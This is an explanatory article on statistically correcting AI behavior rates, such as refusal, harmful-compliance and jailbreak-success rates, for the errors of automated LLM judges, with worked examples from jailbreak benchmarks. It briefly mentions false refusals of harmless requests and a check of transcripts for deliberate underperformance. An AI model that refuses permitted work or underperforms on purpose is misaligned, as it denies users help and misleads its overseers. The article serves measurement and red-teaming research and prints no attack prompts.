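# Correcting AI behavior rates for the errors of automated judges

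## What does an automated judge count, and what can it get wrong?

Developers and outside evaluators describe a language model's behavior largely with rates, such as the share of harmful requests it helps with or the share of ordinary requests it refuses. To measure a rate, they send the model a set of prompts and label each response, called a completion, by whether it shows the behavior.

Machines usually do the labelling, mostly because people are slow and expensive. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, generated 70,080 completions from four models, which would take almost 1,170 hours to read at a minute each. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, say that checking everything by hand becomes infeasible once models write the questions as well as the answers. So evaluators have an automated judge read every completion. The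 judge is either a second language model given written instructions or a smaller classifier trained for the job.

Automated judges make mistakes, and a rate computed from their labels can be off by an amount that ordinary error bars leave out. The two main corrections are Rogan-Gladen, which dates from 1978 and was developed for medical screening surveys with imperfect tests, and prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023. Both estimate the judge's errors from a small number of completions that people have also labelled. Neither is much use until the evaluator has decided what the judge should count.

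### What the rate is a rate of

A behavior rate is the share of completions that show a stated behavior, given a stated set of prompts and sampling settings. Changing any of these changes the rate, sometimes by more than the disputed differences between models.

Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on the prompts. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for its Astra model on a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and here higher is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a refusal rate of 0% on benign prompts about sensitive subjects, where lower is better. A rate may also be meant to cover more than the prompts tested. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance over the larger population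 of similar questions. Intervals for the larger population are wider because they must allow for the choice of questions.

Sampling settings include everything around the prompt. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before the user's message), 94.67% of responses did not facilitate the harm. With the claude.ai website's system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. Larsen changed only the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once over 20 tries for between 18% and 28% of 876 harmful prompts, although some of those changes came from the judge rather than the model.

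The behavior is the hardest part to define. Larsen's rubric has a middle category for answers that give limited information with caveats. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the judge put 5.9% of completions under full compliance and 10.9% in the middle category. The compliance rate is therefore 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether the middle category counts as compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) specified such choices in writing before its judge labelled 7,376 completions. A disclaimer followed by the requested instructions counts as compliance, and an on-topic answer without the actionable specifics counts as refusal. Ambiguous completions are included in the denominator but not in either numerator, which slightly lowers both the compliance rate and the refusal rate.

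From here on, a positive is a completion that shows the behavior being counted. For a refusal rate, the positives are all refusals, wanted or not. For a harmful-compliance rate, the positives are completions that provide harmful help, and refusals are negatives. Some sources use other conventions. Anthropic's 94.67% is a harmful-compliance rate of 5.33% under this one, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats a correct answer as the positive.

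The true rate, written θ, is the share of completions that a reference labelling procedure would label positive. The reference is usually people applying a rubric, with a rule for settling disagreements. People make mistakes too, but for now we treat their labels as correct. The raw rate, written p, is the share that the judge labels positive.

### A running example

Suppose an evaluator counts harmful compliance in 10,000 completions, 20 for each of 500 harmful prompts. The reference procedure would label 336 of the completions harmful, so θ is 3.36%. The judge flags 400, so p is 4.00%. These proportions are plausible for a model that mostly refuses.

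| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 240 | 96 | 336 |
| Truly harmless | 160 | 9,504 | 9,664 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Reading along the rows gives the two numbers that describe the judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive completions that it flags:

$$q_1 = \frac{240}{336} = 71.4\%$$

Specificity is the share of truly negative completions that it leaves alone:

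$$q_0 = \frac{9{,}504}{9{,}664} = 98.3\%$$

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.70 here. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags completions at random has a J of 0 because it flags harmful and harmless ones equally often.

Reading down the columns shows how likely a completion is to be harmful, given the judge's label. Of the 400 flagged completions, 240 (60%) are harmful, and of the 9,600 unflagged ones, 96 (1%) are. These shares depend on how common the behavior is as well as on the judge. If half of all completions were harmful and the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 98% of the completions it flagged would be harmful.

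For most completions, the evaluator has only the judge's label and so can fill in only the bottom row of this table. These n completions form the evaluation set. To estimate the inner cells, the evaluator has people label another m completions that the judge has also labelled. These form the calibration set.

Sometimes people check only what the judge flagged, which fills in half the table. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's documentation of that model, which describes one such check. A Claude model graded 1,000 test transcripts for refusals and deliberate underperformance, and a researcher then reviewed those with suspicious scores. This is a sensible way to investigate incidents, but it is incomplete as a way to measure a rate. In the running example, a reviewer who read all 400 flagged completions would find all 160 false alarms but none of the 96 misses.

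### Why high agreement says little

When a behavior is rare, a judge can agree with the reference on most completions and still miss every instance of the behavior, because nearly all of the agreement comes from the easy negatives. The judge in the example agrees with the reference on 240 + 9,504 completions, or 97.4%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on all 9,664 harmless completions, or 96.6%, and have a sensitivity of zero.

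A real audit, reported in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), shows the same pattern. Two annotators labelled 185 responses to harmful requests without seeing the judge's labels. The judge matched the settled human verdict on unsafe compliance for 178 of them, or 96%, with six false alarms and one missed unsafe response. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.78. These figures imply that the human verdict marked 15 responses as unsafe and that the judge flagged 20, 14 of them correctly. So although the judge was wrong on only 4% of the responses, 30% of its flags were false. With so few unsafe responses, the estimate of agreement is also imprecise, and the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.59 to 0.91.

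Kappa is not really a way out, since it also moves with how common the behavior is, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out. They recommend J, or balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks judges identically. One of their cases compares two judges on 1,000 human-labelled responses of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%; Judge B has 57% and 92%. Plain accuracy prefers B, at 90% against 85%, while J prefers A, at 0.61 against 0.49. (A judge that flagged nothing would have beaten both on accuracy, with 91.7%.)

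Their case for J concerns comparisons between models, because a judge shrinks any true difference between two models to J times its size. The judge with the higher J does not necessarily give the more accurate raw rate. In their counts, Judge A flags 19.6% of the responses and Judge B flags 11.6%, so B's uncorrected rate is much closer to 8.3%. An evaluator who intends to correct the raw rate should care less about how close it is to 8.3% than about J, which measures how well the judge separates positives from negatives.

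Sensitivity and specificity also just swap values if someone reverses which label counts as positive. In *SARSteer* (2025), people re-labelled 500 responses that a judge had marked safe or unsafe. They called 186 unsafe, of which the judge had flagged 183, and 314 safe, of which it had wrongly flagged 43. With unsafe as the positive label, sensitivity is 98.4% and specificity is 86.3%. With safe as the positive label, sensitivity is 86.3% and specificity is 98.4%, so J is 0.85 either way. But the share of the judge's positive labels that are right changes, from 81% for "unsafe" to 99% for "safe".

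A validation score also applies only to the definition of the behavior used in the validation. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) scored 98.33% on 120 examples, half of them refusals and half compliance. It did much worse at measuring false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), where its kappa with human labels was 0.48. It counted a response as compliant even if the response refused first and then offered generic suggestions. A judge with instructions written for false refusals reached a kappa of 0.81. The balanced set of 120 was probably also easier to judge than real output, but the paper's figures can't separate that effect from the effect of changing the definition.

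### Why more completions do not help

Automated judges' errors tend to follow a pattern that repeats in every batch, so they don't cancel out in a large sample as errors scattered evenly in both directions would. All 43 false alarms in the *SARSteer* check were responses that began with a clear refusal and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested legitimate alternatives. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) screened 218,901 completions that a judge had labelled as refusals and marked 36.5% as probably not refusals. The judge's typical mistake was to label a long, hedged, off-topic answer as a refusal. Human annotators checked 138 of the calls made in that screen and confirmed 123.

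Statisticians distinguish two kinds of error, variance and bias. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times with fresh completions, the raw rate would vary from one repeat to the next. Variance measures this spread, and its square root, the standard error, gives the typical size of the spread in the same units as the rate. Bias is the gap between the average raw rate across all the repeats and the true rate. In the running example, the raw rate averages 4.00% and the true rate is 3.36%, so the bias is 0.64 percentage points.

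A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a recipe that ought to capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeats. How often it actually does so is its coverage. The usual recipe for a rate takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

That formula doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. It also treats completions as independent, although 20 answers to the same prompt are not. The table below applies the formula to the example's judge at three sample sizes.

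| Completions labelled by the judge | Standard error (percentage points) | Interval around a raw rate of 4.00% | Coverage of the true 3.36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 2.79% to 5.21% | about 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 3.62% to 4.38% | about 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 3.88% to 4.12% | practically 0% |

With 1,000 completions, the interval is usually wide enough to include the true rate despite the judge's bias. With 100 times as many completions, the interval is ten times narrower but still centred on the biased rate, so it is more likely to miss the true one.

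Lee and colleagues found the same thing in simulation. They gave a judge a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, tried 21 true rates from 0 to 1, and simulated 10,000 evaluations of 1,000 completions at each rate. The nominal 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values. That judge is much less accurate than the one in the running example, which is why the interval already failed with 1,000 completions.

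Outside simulations, the true rate is unknown, but swapping the judge can expose errors. Larsen had two judges label the same 17,520 completions from Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate was 83.1% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 79.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the completions were the same, sampling chance explains none of the 3.8-point gap, and at least one of the rates must be wrong by at least 1.9 points.

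Dropping the judge and relying only on human labels removes the judge's bias but makes the estimate noisier. Chen and colleagues describe the evaluator as having a large evaluation set that gives a biased answer and a small calibration set that gives a noisy one. If people labelled 200 completions drawn at random from the 10,000 in the example, they would expect to find about seven harmful ones. Their estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval would run from roughly 0.9% to 5.9%.

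## How far can judge errors move a reported rate?

In the running example, the raw rate is 0.64 percentage points too high because the judge's 160 false alarms outnumber its 96 misses. Both counts depend on the judge and on how many completions are harmful. If the same judge scored a safer or more harmful model, the error in the raw rate could grow, vanish or change sign.

### From the true rate to the raw rate

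Every flag is either a harmful completion that the judge caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake. A share θ of the completions is harmful, and the judge catches a share q1 of those. The other 1 − θ are harmless, and the judge wrongly flags a share 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two gives

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

In the running example, the harmful completions contribute 2.40 percentage points to the raw rate and the harmless ones contribute 1.60, for a total of 4.00%. The identity uses only arithmetic on the four inner cells of the table, so it holds for any judge, provided q1 and q0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on these same completions.

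Collecting the terms in θ turns the identity into a straight line:

$$p = (1-q_0) + J\theta$$

The judge's expected raw rate is 1.66%, its false-positive rate, when no completion is harmful. It rises by 0.70 points for each percentage point of θ, the true harmful rate, and reaches 71.4%, the judge's sensitivity, when every completion is harmful. Apart from sampling noise, this judge cannot produce a raw rate outside that range.

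Subtracting θ from the raw rate leaves the bias:

$$p-\theta = (1-q_0)(1-\theta) - (1-q_1)\theta$$

This is the share of completions that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. The two are equal when

$$\theta = \frac{1-q_0}{2-q_0-q_1}$$

which is 5.5% in the running example. Below 5.5% the raw rate is too high, and above it the raw rate is too low. That may seem odd for a judge that misses 29% of harmful completions and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of harmless ones. It still overcounts at low rates because it has so many more harmless completions to get wrong.

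If exactly 5.5% of completions were harmful, the judge would miss about 157 harmful completions in 10,000 and wrongly flag about 157 harmless ones. These errors would cancel, so the raw rate would be correct even though 29% of the flags would be false. A raw rate that matches a human estimate is therefore weak evidence that the judge labels individual completions well.

### Why a large improvement can look small

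Suppose the developer retrains the model and the true rate falls from 3.36% to 0.5%, or from 336 harmful completions in 10,000 to 50. The judge now correctly flags about 36 of the 50. It also wrongly flags about 165 of the 9,950 harmless completions, slightly more than before because there are more of them. The raw rate therefore only halves, from 4.0% to 2.0%, although the true rate fell nearly sevenfold.

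The distortion is smaller in percentage points. The true rate fell by 2.86 points and the raw rate by 2.00, which is J times as much. The ratio is distorted more because both raw rates include roughly the same false alarms. Even if retraining had removed the behavior entirely, the judge would still have reported 1.7%. The raw rate would also understate an increase, which is probably more worrying. If harmful compliance rose from 0.5% to 3.36%, the raw rate would only double.

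### How often safety judges are wrong

Four papers from 2026 compare safety judges with human labels in enough detail to apply the identity. All four study jailbreaks, so a positive here is a response in which the attack worked.

Mu (2026) ran six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. One judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. The JailbreakBench judge asks a language model for a single overall verdict. Both used the same underlying model in Mu's test, so differences between their results come from the procedure.

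The research organisation FAR.AI ranks leading models by how well they resist jailbreaks. Its judge uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A response counts as a success only if all three scores clear their thresholds. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a pipeline that detects refusals, decodes disguised text and then scores what remains. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) uses the fourth judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to score an automated attacker that converses with its target over several turns.

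| Judge | Responses with human labels | Who labelled them | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, tested by Mu | 330 non-refusals from GPT-4o mini, under eight attacks | No annotator count | 3.9% (10 of 257) | 8.2% (6 of 73) |
| JailbreakBench, tested by Mu | The same 330 | No annotator count | 11.7% (30 of 257) | 24.7% (18 of 73) |
| Timm and colleagues | 600: 400 balanced by the judge's verdict, 200 random | Five red-teamers, mostly one per response | 2.3% (8 of 354) | 23.6% (58 of 246) |
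| Maple and colleagues | 859, from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models | Nine reviewers for the first 40, one for the rest | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 279 conversations, drawn at random across eight attacker–target pairs | Two PhD students, who settled disagreements | 9.6% (15 of 157) | 14.8% (18 of 122) |

The counts for the first two judges can be calculated from the scores Mu reports. Mu's other set has 400 responses, including refusals, each labeled by three annotators. JADES also did best on this set, with a false-positive rate of 5.8%.

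The FAR.AI figures probably understate the judge's error rates slightly. Before any review, its false-positive rate was 2.9% and its false-negative rate was 28.5%. Reviewers who could not see the earlier verdicts then relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the human disagreed, and they agreed with the judge on 18. Nobody relabelled the other 516, so the review could remove apparent errors but could not find cases where the judge and the first labeller made the same mistake. Balancing 400 of the responses by the judge's verdict can also shift both rates.

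The FAR.AI judge's error rates varied somewhat by subject. It missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, and its false-positive rate was 7.6% for chemical threats but zero in 92 harmless cybersecurity responses. It missed similar shares for the two models with many successful attacks, 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. For GPT-5.5, reviewers found no successful jailbreak in 100 responses, but the judge flagged two, so false positives alone set a floor of 2% on the raw rate when the true rate was zero.

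### Two judges at three true rates

The FAR.AI judge and the ATTCK-R judge separate successes from failures about equally well, with J values of 0.74 and 0.76, but their raw rates differ greatly when successes are rare.

| True rate | Raw rate, FAR.AI judge | Raw rate, ATTCK-R judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 39.3% | 47.4% |

At a true rate of 1%, the FAR.AI judge's reported rate is three times the true rate, and the ATTCK-R judge's is ten times. At 50%, both judges undercount, but the ATTCK-R judge is closer to the true rate. The FAR.AI judge overcounts when the true rate is below 8.7% and undercounts when it is above; for the ATTCK-R judge, the threshold is 39%. An evaluator who relies on raw rates should therefore choose a judge based on the likely true rate. For rare behaviors, the judge needs a very low false-positive rate.

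A very low false-positive rate is hard to verify, though. Even with 354 harmless responses, the 95% interval for the FAR.AI judge's false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. If the true rate of the behavior is 1%, the raw rate would be 1.9% at the lower limit and 5.1% at the upper limit.

Dividing one raw rate by another does not remove the floor set by false alarms either. Maple and colleagues grade each model by dividing its rate of unsafe responses by that of a fixed reference model, partly to offset errors common to both. Division cancels an error that multiplies both rates by the same factor, but false alarms add to the rates. If the running example's judge scores a reference model with a true rate of 0.5% and a tested model with a true rate of 3.36%, the ratio of the raw rates is 2.0, which is graded "Fair" on their scale. The true ratio is 6.7, which is graded "Poor".

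### Reported rates that the error rates rule out

A raw rate must lie between the judge's false-positive rate and its sensitivity, so anyone can check whether a paper's error rates are compatible with its results. The MLCommons error rates and results are incompatible. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses will flag at least 37.9% of all responses, unless it does worse than chance. Yet Maple and colleagues report unsafe-response rates of 11.08% for plain prompts (1.56% for those about violent crime) and 18.65% under attack.

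So 37.9% cannot be the judge's false-positive rate on the benchmark's own responses, where it can be at most about 19% under attack and 11% on plain prompts. The labelled set came from only 15 prompts and mostly different conditions, and its responses may have been harder to judge. Maple and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as precise estimates, but because of this mismatch, readers cannot use the published error rates to work out how far off those estimates are.

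*ATTCK-R* has a similar problem at the other end of the range. Its judge has a sensitivity of 85%, so it should report a success rate of at most about 85%, even if every attack succeeds. But the paper reports an average success rate of 89.6% for GALA, an earlier attack method, against models without a protective system prompt. Sampling error could explain the excess only if nearly every attack had really succeeded. The scoring rule may explain more of it, because an attack counts as successful if the judge reports a severe violation at any turn, and the attacker gets up to eight turns and three tries.

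The paper also makes a slip in applying the identity. Rahman and colleagues round their judge's error rates up to 12% and 15% and conclude that a reported success rate of 70.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 70%. But a true rate of 70% would give

$$0.85 \times 0.70 + 0.12 \times 0.30 = 63.1\%$$

A reported rate of 70.6% corresponds to a true rate of about 80%. The judge's bias would then be close to ten percentage points, while the paper allows a margin of 2.5. The 80% estimate is itself uncertain, because the labelled set counted any violation as a positive and the reported success rate counts only severe ones.

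The upper limit affects FAR.AI's headline result. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if, by the judge's count, it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the judge catches 76.4% of successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score 76.4% on average, and a jailbreak would have to work on 98% of requests to average 75%. Ten jailbreaks passed the test in biology against Grok 4.3, even though the judge caught only two thirds of successes in that domain and even a perfect jailbreak should therefore have fallen short. The judge presumably catches more of the successes that the strongest attacks produce. Weaker attacks that actually work on 75% or 80% of requests would usually fail the test. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have turned up more jailbreaks than they counted.

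### Which responses judges get wrong

In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) sorted human-labelled responses by type and asked three small language models whether each response complied with the request. The table gives the share of responses each model got wrong.

| Type of response | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | 2.9% | 0.0% | 38.2% |
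| Refusal with a safe alternative | 2.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Incoherent text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Incomplete harmful answer | 79.4% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Substantive harmful answer | 73.5% | 82.4% | 30.4% |

As judges, Qwen and Ministral almost never labeled a refusal as compliance, but they missed most of the harmful answers. Gemma caught most of them but wrongly flagged many refusals. One attack's measured success rate was 6% with Qwen as the judge and 88% with Gemma. Not all of that gap is measurement error, because the judge also guided the attack, so each judge scored a different set of responses.

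False alarms often come from responses that share the request's topic without fulfilling it. In one example from Davis and colleagues, a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without being detected. The model opens with "Certainly" and then explains how to investigate a compromised wallet, and the judge counts this as a successful jailbreak. Judges that only search for stock refusal phrases make a related mistake. When a model was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent, it warned parents about the danger. The warning contained none of the listed phrases, so the search counted the response as a success. The same method also counted every incoherent response in the test as a success.

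Maple and colleagues found that disguised responses (encoded, transformed or narrative answers) were harder for both people and machines to assess, and they dropped one attack from their results because the judge could not handle it. They also tuned their judge to avoid missing unsafe responses, which caused more false alarms. The FAR.AI judge's three thresholds instead cause it to miss harmful answers, since an answer that falls short on any one of them counts as a failure. Timm and colleagues do not break down the misses by cause, so it is unclear how many come from this rule.

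Mu concludes that responses are much harder to classify once plain refusals are removed, because the judges' precision (the share of flags that are correct) drops on the set without them. The drop in precision is weak evidence for this, because only 22% of the responses in that set are successes, compared with just over half in the other set, and a smaller share of successes lowers precision by itself. JADES had a slightly lower false-positive rate on the set without plain refusals and caught about the same share of successes in both.

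Knowing which rubric a study used tells you little about its error rates unless you also know the judge model and threshold. StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, came second in Mu's comparison. In the set without refusals, it caught 89% of successes and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Davis and colleagues used the same rubric with their smaller models and a cutoff they had to choose themselves. On two other sets of responses, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.21 and 0.35, compared with 0.85 and 0.90 in Mu's tests.

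## How does the Rogan-Gladen correction work?

The Rogan-Gladen correction comes from epidemiology. A screening test misses some people who have a disease and wrongly flags some who don't, so the share who test positive usually differs from the share who are ill. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to adjust for these errors. To apply their correction to a behavior rate, the evaluator treats the judge as the screening test and the human labels as the definitive diagnosis.

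### Solving for the true rate

The straight line p = (1 − q0) + Jθ gives the raw rate for a known true rate. The evaluator knows the raw rate and wants the true one, so the correction solves the same equation for θ:

$$\theta = \frac{p-(1-q_0)}{J} = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the running example, the raw rate is 4.00% and the judge's false-positive rate is 1.66%. Subtracting leaves 2.34 percentage points of flags beyond what the judge would produce if every completion were harmless. The judge's chance of flagging a completion is 0.70 higher if the completion is harmful, so dividing 2.34 by 0.70 gives the share of completions that are harmful, 3.36%. For the retrained model, the same two steps turn a raw rate of 2.0% into a true rate of 0.5%. The true rate therefore fell nearly sevenfold, although the raw rate only halved.

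If J is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that Rogan and Gladen argued a procedure has to beat chance to count as a test. They add that the formula also works for a judge that does worse than chance, because its labels are still informative once reversed.

Rubrics with more than two labels, such as Larsen's with its middle category, need a table of the judge's error rates for every pair of labels. Lee and colleagues treat that table as a matrix and invert it. In their simulation, a judge that overused the middle of a six-point scale put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that really held 250, and the correction brought the count down to 265. But the corrected count varied about five times as much from run to run as the uncorrected count.

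### How errors in the inputs carry through

The correction above recovers exactly 3.36% because the sensitivity and specificity came from the full table of 10,000 completions. In practice, an evaluator can only estimate them from the calibration set.

Call the errors in the estimated raw rate, specificity and sensitivity e_p, e_0 and e_1, and the resulting error in the corrected rate e. Multiplying both sides of the formula by its denominator gives

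$$(\theta+e)(J+e_0+e_1) = \theta J+e_p+e_0$$

Expanding the left side produces a term e(e_0 + e_1), a product of two errors. If both are small, their product is much smaller and can be dropped. Rearranging the rest gives the linear approximation:

$$e \approx \frac{e_p+(1-\theta)\,e_0-\theta\,e_1}{J}$$

In the running example, overestimating the raw rate by one percentage point makes the corrected rate 1.43 points too high. Overestimating specificity by one point makes it 1.39 points too high, because the evaluator subtracts too few false alarms. Overestimating sensitivity by one point makes it only 0.05 points too low, because so few completions are harmful.

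### The standard error with 400 labels

The three errors are independent if the evaluator draws the calibration set separately from the evaluation set. The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. A share estimated from k independent labels has variance share × (1 − share)/k, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

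Here m0 and m1 are the numbers of truly negative and truly positive completions in the calibration set. The first term is the sampling error of the raw rate. The other two come from estimating the judge's specificity and sensitivity from a limited number of human labels.

Suppose people label 400 completions chosen at random. About 13 will be harmful and 387 harmless.

| Quantity | Labels used to estimate it | Its standard error (points) | Effect of a one-point error | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
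|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 10,000 by the judge | 0.20 | 1.43 | 0.28 | 6% |
| Specificity | About 387, on harmless completions | 0.65 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 65% |
| Sensitivity | About 13, on harmful completions | 12.3 | 0.048 | 0.59 | 28% |

Squaring the contributions, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points on a rate of 3.36%. This calculation treats completions as independent, but there are 20 per prompt, so the true standard error is probably higher.

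Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, even though it is estimated from 387 labels. The judge would wrongly flag only about six of those completions, and the count could easily be four or nine by chance. With everything else fixed, four false alarms would give a corrected rate of 4.2% and nine would give 2.4%.

Running the judge on more completions reduces only the value in the first row of the table. With a million completions instead of 10,000, the standard error would fall from 1.11 to 1.08 points. Quadrupling the human labels to 1,600 would instead cut it to 0.61.

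Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the result depends heavily on a single false positive. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and negative if it had found two.

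Dividing by J magnifies all three errors, so the variance grows with 1/J². In the running example, J is 0.70, which multiplies the errors by 1.4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a much worse case. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and their J values were only 0.09 and 0.18. The corrected intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

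### An interval that allows for the judge

The obvious confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors. It works badly with small counts. If the judge made no false alarms on the 387 harmless completions, its estimated specificity would be 100% and the second term of the variance would be zero, as if the evaluator knew the specificity exactly.

Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014. Their method first adds one correct and one incorrect judgment to each of the two calibration groups, and about two flagged and two unflagged completions to the evaluation set. With z = 1.96, the adjusted quantities are

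$$\tilde q_0=\frac{m_0\hat q_0+1}{m_0+2},\qquad \tilde q_1=\frac{m_1\hat q_1+1}{m_1+2},\qquad \tilde p=\frac{n\hat p+z^2/2}{n+z^2}$$

Putting these into the correction gives an adjusted rate θ̃, and putting them into the variance formula, with the enlarged sample sizes, gives an adjusted standard error. The interval is θ̃ + d plus or minus 1.96 adjusted standard errors, where d is a small shift of the centre:

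$$d = 2z^2\left[\tilde\theta\,\frac{\tilde q_1(1-\tilde q_1)}{m_1+2}-(1-\tilde\theta)\,\frac{\tilde q_0(1-\tilde q_0)}{m_0+2}\right]$$

Suppose the judge flags 9 of the 13 harmful completions in the calibration set and 6 of the 387 harmless ones. The corrected rate is then 3.6%, with a Lang-Reiczigel interval of 1.4% to 6.2%. The usual interval around the raw rate, 3.62% to 4.38%, is about a sixth as wide.

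Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several intervals on almost a million simulated surveys. The older methods' intervals contained the true prevalence much less often than they should have. Most of these methods treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for uncertainty in both but relies on a normal approximation, and its coverage was also too low. The Lang-Reiczigel interval had about the right coverage, as did a Bayesian method with very slightly shorter intervals. But the simulations drew the true prevalence evenly from 0 to 100% and used at least 50 cases for each estimate of sensitivity, so they are weak evidence about rare behaviors with 13 positives.

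Lee and colleagues tested the interval in their simulation of a judge with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, where the interval around the raw rate almost always missed the true rate. With 200 simulated human labels, half of them on true positives, coverage stayed close to 95% at every true rate. But the intervals were wide. At a true rate of 5%, the variance formula gives a margin of about 15 points either way, so an evaluator could conclude little more than that the rate was below about 20%.

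Lee and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Here a positive is a comparison that the model under study won, and the true rate is its win rate according to the human votes. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same comparisons. They used a random 10% of the votes for calibration, estimated the win rate on the other 90%, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

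| Model | Win rate by human votes | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average interval length (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.0% | 97% | 21.0 |
| Claude-v1 | 78.6% | 95% | 26.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.1% | 99% | 17.8 |
| Alpaca-13B | 35.8% | 96% | 19.3 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 30.0% | 97% | 25.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.9% | 99% | 26.7 |

The intervals contained the human win rate at least as often as intended, although 100 splits of the same votes give only a rough measure of coverage. The intervals were too wide to distinguish GPT-4 from Claude-v1, whose win rates are 6.4 points apart.

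### Estimates below 0 or above 1

The corrected rate is negative whenever the raw rate is below the judge's estimated false-positive rate, and above 100% whenever the raw rate exceeds the estimated sensitivity. For a rare behavior, chance can easily produce a negative result. The retrained model in the running example has a true rate of 0.5% and a raw rate of 2.0%. If the calibration set has 398 harmless completions, the judge will wrongly flag eight or more of them about a third of the time, which makes the corrected rate negative. About one in seven random sets of 400 completions would contain no harmful ones, making it impossible to estimate sensitivity.

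Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as zero. This is reasonable for a single model, but averaging such estimates over many models or topics gives a figure that is too high, because rounding up to zero reduces only the underestimates. The Bayesian method that Flor and colleagues tested avoids this problem by assigning probability only to rates between 0 and 1.

A large negative corrected rate usually means that the error rates don't apply to the completions being counted. The FAR.AI judge flagged 2% of GPT-5.5's responses, and correcting for the judge's overall error rates gives −0.35%, which is easily compatible with a true rate of zero. The mismatched MLCommons error rates would turn the raw rate of 11.08% on plain prompts into −59%, and replacing that with zero would hide the mismatch.

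### When the correction makes the estimate worse

Correcting a rate removes bias but adds variance. Mean squared error combines the two as the squared bias plus the variance. Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, showed that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. According to Fiedler, Greiner derived this from a second-order Taylor expansion, which keeps the products of errors that the linear approximation drops, and confirmed it by simulation.

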